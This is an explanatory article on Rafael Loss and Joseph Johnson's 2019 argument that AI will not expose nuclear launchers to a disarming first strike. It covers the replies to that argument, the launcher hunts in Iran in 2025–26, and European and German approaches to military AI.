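# Rafael Loss on AI, nuclear deterrence and European military AI

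## Rafael Loss's career and the nuclear question he took up

Rafael Loss is a German defence analyst who writes about nuclear strategy, the German armed forces and the defence of Europe against Russia. A small part of his work concerns artificial intelligence. His main contribution on that subject is a 2019 article with the computer scientist Joseph Johnson, in which they argued that AI would not expose nuclear arsenals to a disarming first strike. Most of his later writing deals with German defence policy, European public opinion and how Europe could deter Russia without the United States.

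### Career

Loss earned a bachelor's degree in political science at the University of Bremen. Around the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014, he interned at the German Foreign Office and with two members of the Bundestag. Loss recalls in *Five-year updates*, a piece for the alumni pages of the Fletcher School at Tufts University in Massachusetts, that he wanted to study conflict more closely but found little on offer at German universities. So he applied for a Fulbright fellowship, the US government's exchange award, and started a master's degree at Fletcher in the autumn of 2015.

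In his last semester, Loss wrote an essay for a seminar on nuclear dilemmas. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers, accepted the essay, which helped him get a job at the Center for Global Security Research. The center is the policy-research arm of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It listed his subjects as nuclear strategy, extended deterrence, arms control and the effects of new technologies on strategic stability. His article with Johnson came out of his years there, which makes sense because Livermore puts policy analysts and computer scientists in the same building.

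In March 2020, ten days before Berlin's first Covid lockdown, he joined the Berlin office of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. According to an author note in the German magazine *Aufruhr*, he was a data manager and coordinated the Rethink:Europe project. His early work included a tracker of the help European countries gave each other during the pandemic, which had more than 1,200 entries by September 2020. He later became a policy fellow working on military operations, defence technology and nuclear strategy. Russia's nuclear threats during its war on Ukraine drew him back to nuclear issues, which he had worked on in California.

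He has since left ECFR, which now describes him in the past tense. *Making defence European again*, a paper he published in June 2026 with his colleagues Marta Prochwicz Jazowska and Jana Puglierin, still introduced him as a policy fellow.

### How hidden weapons deter

Nuclear deterrence works by the threat of retaliation, which is credible only if some of a country's nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. Strategists call these weapons a second-strike force, and they are typically on submarines or mobile launchers. They have to survive a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

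A state can protect its nuclear weapons by burying them in concrete silos, building many of them, or hiding them. A silo does not move and rivals know its location, so its survival depends on how accurate the incoming warhead is. Hiding a weapon avoids this problem because an attacker cannot aim at what it has not located.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Sea water absorbs light and most radio waves over short distances, so radar and cameras are of little use against a submerged boat, and hunters have to listen for it. Missile submarines are built to be quiet, can stay submerged for months, and carry missiles with enough range to let them wait almost anywhere in a very large stretch of ocean. They are easier to find when they leave port or pass through a narrow stretch of sea, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Russian submarines cross on their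 way into the Atlantic.

A mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding. In peacetime it may sit in a garrison that rivals know about, but in a crisis it drives off into forests, tunnels or ordinary road traffic. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres from where the attacker last saw it. An hour-old photograph is therefore almost useless, and the attacker needs something like continuous ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the collection and analysis of information used to find and follow targets).

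This makes the standard for a successful counterforce strike very high. The attacker must find each launcher, identify it, track it until the warhead arrives, and hit it. It must do this for the whole force at nearly the same moment, because any launcher that survives the first few minutes can fire. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has 50 launchers and the attacker gets each of the four steps right 98 per cent of the time. The chance of destroying any one launcher is then 0.98 to the fourth power, or about 92 per cent. On average four launchers survive, each with a missile that could destroy a city, and the chance of destroying all 50 is less than 2 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to succeed against each launcher about 99.8 per cent of the time.

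The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which isn't true of real forces. A decoy that fools the attacker once will probably fool it again, but an attacker that breaks the defender's codes may locate the whole force at once. Missile defences also matter, because an attacker that expects to shoot down a few incoming missiles can tolerate a few surviving launchers. And some second-strike forces are small in number, whatever they carry. Britain normally keeps a single missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy that could reliably follow it would have overcome the main obstacle to destroying the force.

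Both sides' beliefs about these odds matter about as much as the odds themselves. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, adds that war is still possible under this condition, but would start only because someone had chosen it, not because a frightened government felt it had to shoot before it lost its weapons. If a state suspects, even wrongly, that an enemy can see its launchers, it has reasons to scatter them early, let officers in the field fire them, or fire first. Its enemy can work this out, and then has a reason to fire first as well.

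The odds of a successful counterforce strike also matter to allies. Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to protect allies with its own nuclear weapons, and Europe has traditionally relied on the American promise, as the European Nuclear Study Group's *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026) notes. Any such promise is open to doubt because the protector puts its own cities at risk for someone else's. If it could destroy most of the attacker's arsenal in a counterforce strike, the risk would shrink and the promise would be easier to believe. This is one reason some American strategists have wanted good counterforce weapons even though those weapons make rivals nervous. Loss's ECFR papers on deterrence start instead with an American promise that Europeans no longer trust.

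### The worry that machines would find them

By 2019 a significant number of analysts thought nuclear forces were getting harder to hide. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued this in "The New Era of Counterforce", a 2017 article in *International Security*. They attributed the change to computing in general, with AI only one part of it, and thought it was weakening both concealment and hardening as protections for nuclear forces.

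Better guidance had made warheads so accurate that hardened silos no longer offered much protection. Lieber and Press calculated that in 1985 an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. By 2017 the chance was 74 per cent. For a submarine-launched missile, it rose from 9 to 80 per cent over the same period.

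The other was concealment. They pointed to several mutually reinforcing trends in remote sensing: more kinds of sensor platform, more kinds of signal to collect, longer unbroken observation, sharper resolution and much faster data transmission. Using North Korea's mobile launchers as an example, they estimated the share of the country's road network that radar satellites and drones could keep under watch. They concluded that arsenals around the world were becoming far more vulnerable, that protecting them would take more effort, and that governments should be wary of deep cuts, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to find.

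The argument about silos is stronger than the one about concealment. The silo figures come from a calculation about fixed targets at known places, which leaves little to dispute once one accepts the accuracy of the missiles. The claim about concealment describes a trend. North Korea also favours the attacker because it is small, has a limited road network and is within easy reach of American and South Korean aircraft. Russia has far more room to hide its launchers and can shoot at the drones searching for them. Lieber and Press showed that a weak nuclear state has good reason to worry, but whether a strong one does depends on how far the trend goes.

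A year later, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn focused the question on AI in "How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?", a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy. They drew on 2017 workshops where nuclear specialists and AI researchers were asked to look ahead to 2040. The mechanism at issue was data processing. Satellites and drones already collect more images than people can examine, so a launcher may appear in a picture that nobody looks at in time. A program that recognises vehicles in images and checks them against radar returns and intercepted radio signals could in principle identify the launcher while the information is still current.

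The experts disagreed about whether this would work. Some thought the technical problem was so hard that AI would make little difference to nuclear strategy. Others expected AI to become very capable, and a third group worried most that an adversary could hack such a system or feed it false data. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI had considerable potential to undermine the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040, and that its effect would depend at least as much on what rivals believed it could do as on what it could actually do. A tracking system that works only partly could be destabilising if Moscow or Beijing could not tell how good it was. Geist and Lohn also thought better monitoring might reassure governments that no attack was coming.

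That conclusion is harder to refute or confirm than Lieber and Press's. It came from discussions among informed people, not from a test of any tracking system, and a claim about perceptions can be true even if the technology disappoints. But a government's fear needs some basis, and a state has less cause to panic if it knows of good technical reasons to think that no foreseeable system could find nearly every launcher. Loss and Johnson took up that technical question the following year.

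The worry has changed little since the end of the decade. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after November 2024, describes drones that keep mobile launchers under constant watch while algorithms combine intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data from many sources in near real time. At sea, sensors placed in advance on the bottom of narrow passages could give warning of a passing missile submarine, and the US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean programme sought to train software to track better than people can. The essay concedes that there is still too little evidence to say how AI affects strategic stability.

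### AI in command and early warning

Loss wrote mainly about the search for hidden weapons, where AI is dangerous if it works well. Much of the public alarm about AI and nuclear war is instead about a nuclear state using AI in its own systems for detecting an attack and deciding how to respond. The danger in early warning is that AI makes a mistake and people believe it.

The usual illustration is a false alarm from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* uses the episode to explain what could go wrong with a machine-learning system in the same job. Such a system learns from examples, and because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks, its builders would have to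 train it on simulated ones. An enemy might deceive it. The officer watching it might also trust it too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and fail to question a false alarm.

The essay describes other ways to reach the same outcome. A leader might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, as Russia has said it intends to do with its Poseidon torpedo. Or AI might speed up conventional fighting so much that a government plans to launch at the first warning of an attack, because it fears losing before it can decide anything.

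Much of this has a reasonable answer. Leaders like to keep control of nuclear weapons. Armed forces test critical equipment hard because they want it to work, so a military seems unlikely to hand over early warning to a machine it cannot properly test. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons.

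One reason might be that the state fears losing its weapons. The essay's central claim is that the less confident states are in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits this pattern. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, though historians still dispute how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. If the claim is right, the safety of early warning and command depends in part on whether submarines and mobile launchers can stay hidden.

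## The 2019 argument that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, Loss and Johnson (2019) argued that it would not. They wrote for *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, while Johnson was a doctoral student in computer science at Brigham Young University. They expected AI to improve the search for nuclear weapons only modestly for the foreseeable future. Nearly all of their technical argument was about recognising mobile launchers in images. They listed missile submarines among the weapons that other strategists worried about, but said little about how software might find one.

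### The argument step by step

They argue that AI would have to find practically every enemy launcher to undo nuclear deterrence, because even one surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate.

Experience suggested that this was a long way off. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition controlled the air over Iraq and had far better information than its enemy, yet it struggled to find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Loss and Johnson give several reasons why software would not solve this problem.

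One problem is a shortage of pictures. An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and there are far fewer photographs of missile launchers than of commercial trucks. If a training set has 10,000 trucks and 100 launchers, a program that labels every image a truck is right 99 per cent of the time but never finds a launcher. Training for overall accuracy therefore pushes the program towards false negatives, or missed targets. Developers can add synthetic launcher images, made for instance by warping real ones, but this leads to false positives, in which the program reports harmless trucks as targets because they resemble the synthetic launchers.

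A picture also doesn't show what a vehicle is for. People can often guess an object's function from its shape, but Loss and Johnson thought AI still struggled to do this. Sharper images, or three-dimensional models built from several angles, give a program more features to work with, but the memory and time it needs then grow exponentially, a problem computer scientists call the curse of dimensionality.

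The next step is a general limit on machine learning. A program that learns only the strongest patterns in its data makes systematic mistakes, which statisticians call bias. A program that learns every pattern also learns the accidents of that particular data set, so its answers would change a lot if it had trained on a different one. This is variance. For numerical predictions, the average squared error is the sum of three parts:

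expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Reducing bias generally raises variance, and reducing variance generally raises bias. No choice of algorithm removes the noise.

These problems would arise even in a search for wild animals. Launchers are harder to find because their owners can hide them, change their design, or slip misleading pictures into the attacker's training data. The attacker also gets only one try. A company can correct software that misreads a road sign, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real arsenal, and Loss and Johnson doubted that simulations could make up for this.

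### How close to perfect the search must be

Loss and Johnson put no numbers on "near-perfect". Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker's system finds each one with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 per cent. If the system finds each launcher with a probability of 0.999, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Small arsenals are much more exposed to an imperfect search, since the first system would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding every launcher if the country had only 10.

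If there are also 10,000 trucks on the same roads and the system mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers, it reports 100 trucks along with about 99 launchers, so about half of its target list is wrong. Its operators could lower the threshold for identifying a launcher so that the system catches 99.9 per cent of them. If that raised the false-positive rate to 5 per cent, the list would include 500 trucks, and hitting everything on it would take about 600 weapons.

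The example shows a gap in the argument about scarce data. A classifier trained on few pictures of launchers won't necessarily miss them, because its developers can weight misses much more heavily than false alarms. This produces more false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on how easily someone can check the list of possible launchers.

The attacker's odds also depend on whether detection errors are independent. If all 100 launchers used the same camouflage, the system might find all of them 99 per cent of the time and none the other 1 per cent. The attacker would then have a much better chance of complete success, but also a small chance of facing the whole arsenal. An attacker can't judge these risks without knowing how the system's errors cluster.

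### The parts that have aged badly

The article's weakest part is its illustration of why extra computing power won't help. Loss and Johnson use the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Ten cities have 3,628,800 possible orderings, which a desktop computer can check in seconds. Sixty cities have more possible orderings than there are atoms in the known universe. With 120 cities, they write, a supercomputer with a processor for every atom would need longer than the age of the universe to check them all.

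That is true of a computer that checks every route, but nobody solves large cases that way. Exact methods prove that no tour can be shorter than a certain length, which rules out huge numbers of routes without checking each one. Martin Grötschel found the shortest tour of 120 West German cities in 1977, according to the University of Waterloo's *120 Western German Cities*. In 2001 four mathematicians solved a tour of 15,112 German cities, using a network of 110 processors and a total of 22.6 years of computer time, according to the university's *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP*.

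The theory behind the example is sound, because the worst cases still become harder very quickly as the problem grows. But the example doesn't fit the search for launchers well. Once a classifier is trained, checking twice as many images takes about twice as much computing, and an attacker planning drone flights can use a good route instead of the best one.

Loss and Johnson also wrote that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples and was likely to fail badly in a new environment. This no longer holds as a general claim about AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in "ARC-AGI-3", humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results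 that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

Results from a puzzle game may not carry over to radar images of forests, though, and the evidence from overhead images is more mixed. Some methods can now find a new kind of object in satellite images from a few examples. The one described in *Earth AI* (2025) combines a large pretrained detector with a small classifier that needs only those few examples.

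The best evidence on radar, which works at night and through cloud, comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Nathan Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, adapted a general vision model to radar images and tested how well it could tell ground vehicles apart. When all the labelled images it learned from were synthetic, his best version correctly identified 74 per cent of real images across ten types of vehicle. Models without radar training scored between 20 and 33 per cent. This is good progress in using synthetic data, which Loss and Johnson distrusted.

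Accuracy fell sharply when the vehicles' surroundings changed. On a test with 40 types of vehicle, it was about 97 per cent when the test images came from the same conditions as the training images. When the training vehicles stood against simple backgrounds and the test vehicles stood in clutter, the best version scored 45 per cent. Sorting vehicles into 40 types is harder than separating launchers from everything else, and Inkawhich deliberately used a simple classifier for these tests, but the drop is still much as Loss and Johnson would have predicted.

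Models are also far from reliable at finding objects in ordinary satellite photographs. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) compares models on a test that requires an accurately angled box around each object. All but one scored below 60 per cent on a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms. Armed forces have better sensors and secret data, so public tests may understate what they can do, but the difference would have to be very large for armed forces to reach 99.9 per cent.

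### Kallenborn's reply

Three weeks after the article appeared, Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst who specialises in drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, replied in the same magazine with *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He accepted most of the technical limits but objected that no military would use a classifier alone. Spies, satellites and anti-submarine forces narrow the search, and people can check what the software reports. With AI, a military can also send out many cheap, coordinated drones with different sensors.

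Kallenborn also applied this to submarines. News reports described drones over the American base at Bangor, Washington, home to eight missile submarines. He pointed out that an adversary could use such drones to collect training images and to note when a submarine left port. Knowing the departure time greatly reduces the area of ocean to search.

In the example above, checking the list of 600 removes false positives but can also remove real launchers. Suppose analysts reject 99 per cent of the trucks, leaving five. If each real launcher also has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected, the chance of ending up with all 100 falls from 90 per cent to 33 per cent. Checking also can't restore a launcher that the first search missed.

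If two separate systems each find 99 per cent of the launchers and the attacker pools their reports, the chance of finding all 100 rises to about 99 per cent, provided the systems miss different launchers. This is the best case for Kallenborn's view, but it depends heavily on that condition, and a camera and a radar would both miss a launcher inside a mountain.

Kallenborn also argued that AI needs to help only for a moment, because an attacker could wait until luck and good intelligence gave it every launcher's position at once. "Even a peephole is a window," he wrote. But the attacker would have to know that it had found every launcher, and finding 100 does not prove that there is no 101st. Kallenborn himself expected any thoughtful adversary to wait until it was confident, and he described the likely effect on deterrence as significant but not apocalyptic. The problem of missed launchers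 does not weaken his point about crises. Neither side would know how much the other could see, so if one government moved its bombers to safety, the other might think it was preparing to attack.

Loss and Johnson had already conceded much of this near the end of their article. They wrote that a leader might judge an imperfect counterforce capability "good enough", especially a leader with too much faith in missile defences. States with small arsenals would find it hard to believe promises that nobody would use AI against them. They might keep warheads with their missile units, or pre-delegate, giving commanders authority before a war to take certain actions without further political approval. Either step makes nuclear use more likely, including by accident.

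Loss and Johnson blamed such dangers on the old difficulty of making threats and reassurances credible, not on AI itself. That distinction is somewhat weak, because if fear of AI leads a small nuclear state to loosen control of its weapons, AI has raised the risk of war, even if the strike the state feared would have failed.

### The launcher hunts over Iran

In 2019, the main precedent for hunting mobile missile launchers was the 1991 campaign in Iraq. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project, writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis that the launcher hunts in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 achieved little. He considers Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 arguably the first air campaign to succeed against mobile launchers at scale. Israel claimed that Iran lost 120 launchers, a third of its force, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for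 Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda put the loss at about half of some 400 launchers in a *Foreign Affairs* article, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, American forces had something close to the combination Kallenborn had described. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video with AI, and Loss and Johnson used it to explain why strategists were worried. It has since produced the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets, and people check them.

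According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, about 20 people using the system in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. The Pentagon and Palantir, the system's main contractor, declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well it had performed.

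One of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab, in a building that had been part of a military complex. Michael Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that more than 170 people died, most of them students. It isn't publicly known whether software helped choose the building, but the strike is a terrible example of how little a building's exterior may reveal about its use.

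Nobody outside the governments involved has a reliable count of how many launchers the attackers found and missed. On 11 March the Israeli military believed that about 160 of some 500 launchers still worked, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). Progress then seems to have stalled, as Israeli and Western estimates of the share destroyed had barely moved in a week of intensive strikes, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). By early April the Americans estimated that about half of the launchers were intact, while Israel estimated that 20 to 25 per cent still worked. Israel Hayom (2026) attributed the difference to launchers trapped in tunnels, which Israel counted as lost and the Americans did not.

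Iran then reopened many of its tunnels. In May, American intelligence agencies assessed that it still fielded about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers, according to a *New York Times* article republished by the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, called such press reports "not accurate" but gave no figure of his own, according to FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026). FDD, a Washington institute that favours further strikes, estimates that Iran lost about half of its launchers.

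Even the highest of these figures is far below what a disarming strike needs, and the attackers had weeks rather than the minutes such a strike would allow. The US Air Force also had local control of the air, which nobody could count on against Russia or China. That control let American drones find and mark targets deep inside Iran, but the United States still lost up to 11 of them, according to FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026).

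The war in Iran supports Loss and Johnson's conclusion, but only partly for their reasons. They expected target recognition to fail. In Iran, the attackers often knew which mountain the launchers were in but lacked enough bunker-busting bombs to destroy them, so they sealed the entrances.

It also matters whether a launcher is detected before or after it fires. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that drones caught many launchers as they left their tunnels, and satellites spotted the heat of others when they fired. Ynet reports that Israel's air force has an AI system called Tashan that identifies launchers immediately after a launch. This is very useful in a long conventional war because it can stop a launcher from firing again, but against a nuclear force, detection after the first launch is too late.

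China is a harder test of what counts as "good enough". CSIS models an American strike in the 2030s on Chinese mobile missiles at high alert, and finds that at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, might survive. By the standard of the 2019 article, such a strike would fail by a wide margin. But advocates of missile defence want future American systems to be able to stop an attack of about that size, and Loss and Johnson worried about this combination of a first strike and missile defence. CSIS also warns that attempting the strike would be dangerous, because it would use up too many of the warheads that deter Russia and the United States could not be sure of controlling the air over China.

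### What leaders believe they can destroy

Recent writers mostly share Loss and Johnson's doubts about a perfect strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, expects launchers on land to have moved by the time weapons arrive. He also expects the drones that might follow submarines to be held back by their small size, limited power and the difficulty of communicating under water.

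Loss's confidence depends on AI and related technologies, such as batteries, not advancing faster than most experts assume. Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the possibility of faster progress more seriously and argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another.

Horowitz is more worried about misplaced trust. He argues that people tend to overrate a new technology, then underrate it once it disappoints them, and only later judge it about right. The early period is the most dangerous, because a government that overestimates its surveillance may take chances in a crisis. Ten days into the 2026 war, Donald Trump told CBS News that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". Two months later his own intelligence agencies assessed that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of them. Trump may not have believed what he said, since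 presidents exaggerate in wartime. But a leader who sincerely made the same mistake about a nuclear arsenal might order the "good enough" strike.

Paul Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. That is reassuring about automated launch decisions, but less so about the search for launchers, because software that finds a conventional launcher could help to find a nuclear one. Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the output of systems such as Maven may shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing.

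The concession about pre-delegation also has a recent parallel. Hoffmann writes for CEPA that as the 2026 strikes damaged Iran's command system, Iran presumably came to rely on small units that were authorized in advance to carry out approved attacks and that sometimes acted on their own initiative. Those units had conventional missiles. A nuclear state that responded to a launcher hunt in the same way would leave decisions about nuclear use to officers who might have lost contact with their government.

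## ECFR's research on military AI in Germany and Europe

Ulrike Franke, a policy fellow at ECFR, wrote its main study of military AI, *Not smart enough* (December 2019). Loss joined ECFR's Berlin office three months later, and Franke doesn't mention him in her acknowledgements.

Loss published very little about AI while at ECFR. None of the pieces listed on his ECFR profile has AI in its title or summary. He and Franke worked together on a monitor of European cohesion and a survey of more than 800 people who work on European policy. Loss wrote about ground-based air defence in *A Roof Over Europe?*, a working paper for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy. The best guide to his later views on drones, autonomy and military software is a few passages in the June 2026 paper he wrote with Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin.

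### France, Germany and Britain in 2019

Franke thought the public debate about military AI had narrowed to "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Many of the uses she described are more routine and make existing work faster or cheaper, such as sorting drone video, as Project Maven did, or predicting when an aircraft part will fail. She saw the clearest prospect of new capabilities in uncrewed vehicles and in swarms, where many cheap machines act independently but in coordination. Like Loss and Johnson, she considered most AI of the time brittle, because it failed at tasks slightly different from those it was trained on.

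She then compared how the three largest European powers approached the subject, using official documents, interviews and private conversations, and reports on industry projects.

French leaders treated AI as a competition between powers. A team under Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the national strategy of March 2018. It warned that European states could become "cybercolonies" of the United States and China, and made defence one of four priority sectors. The defence ministry planned to invest €100 million a year in AI research. In September 2019 France became the first European state to publish a strategy specifically on military AI. French defence officials ranked the United States and China as AI "superpowers" and put France in a "second circle" with Germany, Britain, Israel, Japan and a few others. They worried repeatedly about depending on foreign companies.

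The German government treated AI as an economic and social matter. The ministries for research, the economy and labour led work on the national strategy of November 2018, which mainly aimed to keep German manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, from falling behind foreign competitors. In its 47 pages, Franke found one sentence on defence, which left the subject to the defence ministry. Officials were comfortable discussing military AI in public only as an arms control problem. The Foreign Ministry held a conference on autonomous weapons in March 2019, and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) worked on how to regulate them.

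The German army's development office was an exception. In October 2019 it published a paper that proposed using AI for image recognition, small drones, personnel and equipment management, and training. One of the paper's authors told Franke that the defence ministry was not particularly pleased.

Britain was somewhere in between. It had no overall strategy for military AI, but its defence ministry put AI first in a list of 16 strategic challenges and ran a range of research projects. Its controversial definition of an autonomous weapon covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that hardly any conceivable weapon would meet. Franke pointed out that Britain could therefore develop autonomous weapons while denying that it was. A House of Lords committee asked the government to bring the definition into line with other countries', but the government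 refused.

A comparison of three countries' documents can't show how well their armed forces used AI or what they were doing in secret. Some of the British evidence came from the ministry's answer to a freedom of information request, because the projects hardly featured in public debate. The German ministry rarely published doctrine, so its public silence was weak evidence about its plans. It had in fact drawn up its own AI concept in 2019.

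The difference in tone may also be partly because Villani's experts could write with more enthusiasm than German ministries that had to agree on a text. The polls Franke cites don't show whether French and German attitudes differ, because they asked different questions. In one, 73 per cent of French people had a positive view of AI, and in another, 69 per cent of Germans expected it to destroy a massive number of jobs, but a person could easily hold both views.

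Her central finding is still convincing because it doesn't depend on tone. France had a published military strategy, a budget and plans for new bodies to help its forces adopt AI, while Germany had non-binding suggestions from one army office.

Franke called her account a snapshot, but she expected some of the differences to last because they seemed to have deep philosophical or cultural roots. She worried about joint projects such as the Future Combat Air System, a planned French, German and Spanish fighter that would fly with swarms of autonomous drones. The project could run into trouble if France pushed towards autonomous weapons and Germany held back. She wanted the European Commission to draft a common strategy that would set limits on autonomous weapons and encourage shared work, for instance on systems for training algorithms.

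### Loss and his co-authors on military technology

*Making defence European again* discusses military technology in the context of the war in Ukraine and has no section on AI. In Ukraine, both sides find and destroy targets at ever greater distances and in ever less time. Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin consider European intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance seriously inadequate for this kind of war. Europeans still have some advantages thanks to US contributions to NATO, but they could fall behind Russia without better targeting systems of their own.

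Some of the remedies the authors suggest are modest. Ukrainian soldiers use their own smartphones for reconnaissance and battle management, and Ukraine has set up cells that combine intelligence from different sources. The authors think Europeans could copy both. If European governments send a force to Ukraine after a ceasefire, its members could bring such methods home.

This is consistent with Loss's doubts in 2019 that AI could find hidden launchers. An army gains a great deal by finding seven out of ten enemy guns in time to hit them, but a counterforce strike that finds only seven out of ten nuclear launchers fails disastrously.

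The authors argue that autonomous and remote-controlled systems change combined-arms warfare, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft cover one another's weaknesses, but don't make it obsolete. A brigade with reconnaissance and strike drones will have an advantage over one without them because it can find and attack an enemy earlier and from farther away. But armies have to fit the drones in with their older equipment, write plans for using them, and find training areas large enough to practise. The authors also suggest using long-range drones and expendable cruise missiles to overwhelm Russian air defences, which would give more expensive missiles a better chance of getting through.

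They warn against simply copying Ukraine, whose tactics reflect ingenuity but also a shortage of equipment that has kept it in a war of attrition. The caution is useful because what drones have done in Ukraine doesn't show what an army with enough aircraft and artillery would have done instead.

European forces depend on the United States for command-and-control systems and key software platforms, and Washington could use this as leverage. The French strategists of 2019 wanted to avoid that risk, but the authors accept it. European replacements for the most important systems will take a decade or more to mature, and the authors think the danger of Russian aggression is greatest in the next five to seven years. They therefore want governments to buy from allies while they develop European systems, because they consider a weapon that depends on American software better than no weapon.

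That is sensible for a missile that would work for years without its maker's help. It's less clearly right for AI that recognises targets, because the software needs new training when an enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. A buyer that can't do this training itself depends on the supplier throughout the war. The authors don't make this distinction, though their advice to spread purchases across several suppliers would reduce the problem.

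The paper has three authors, and its passages aren't individually credited. Loss worked on drones and targeting at ECFR, so he probably had a large part in those sections, but the views belong to all three.

### German military AI after Franke's study

Much of Franke's description of Germany is now out of date. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the defence ministry's concept for AI, took effect on 9 April 2026, and the ministry has released a public version. *Künstliche Intelligenz* says that people often wrongly equate AI in the Bundeswehr with lethal autonomous weapons, a complaint Franke also made. The ministry expects AI to speed up the whole chain from sensor to weapon, making combat faster, more precise and more spread out. Its risk assessments of an AI system must also cover the risks of not using it, including inferiority to an enemy that does.

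Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) has become less secretive about strategy in general. In 2026 it also produced what it describes as the first military strategy in the Federal Republic's history.

German experts have moved in the same direction. SWP's *New Technologies for the Bundeswehr* (2024) urged the armed forces to adopt new technology faster and more widely, whereas Franke had found the same think tank focused on regulation. The Bundeswehr's institute for strategic studies published Werner's *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* ("More Ready for War through AI?", 2026), a paper on how AI might develop in the armed forces.

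Britain published a Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2022 that aimed to make its forces "AI-ready", according to *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence*. France started a national AI training programme and continued work on ARTEMIS, its platform for processing large amounts of military data.

Germany's Bundeswehr decided to buy loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area before diving at a target, while it still had no AI strategy, Stenglin reported in *KI im Militär* for the news service Table.Media. In November 2026, two types of German one-way attack drone passed live-fire trials. The procurement office planned first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year, according to Höller (2026) in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*.

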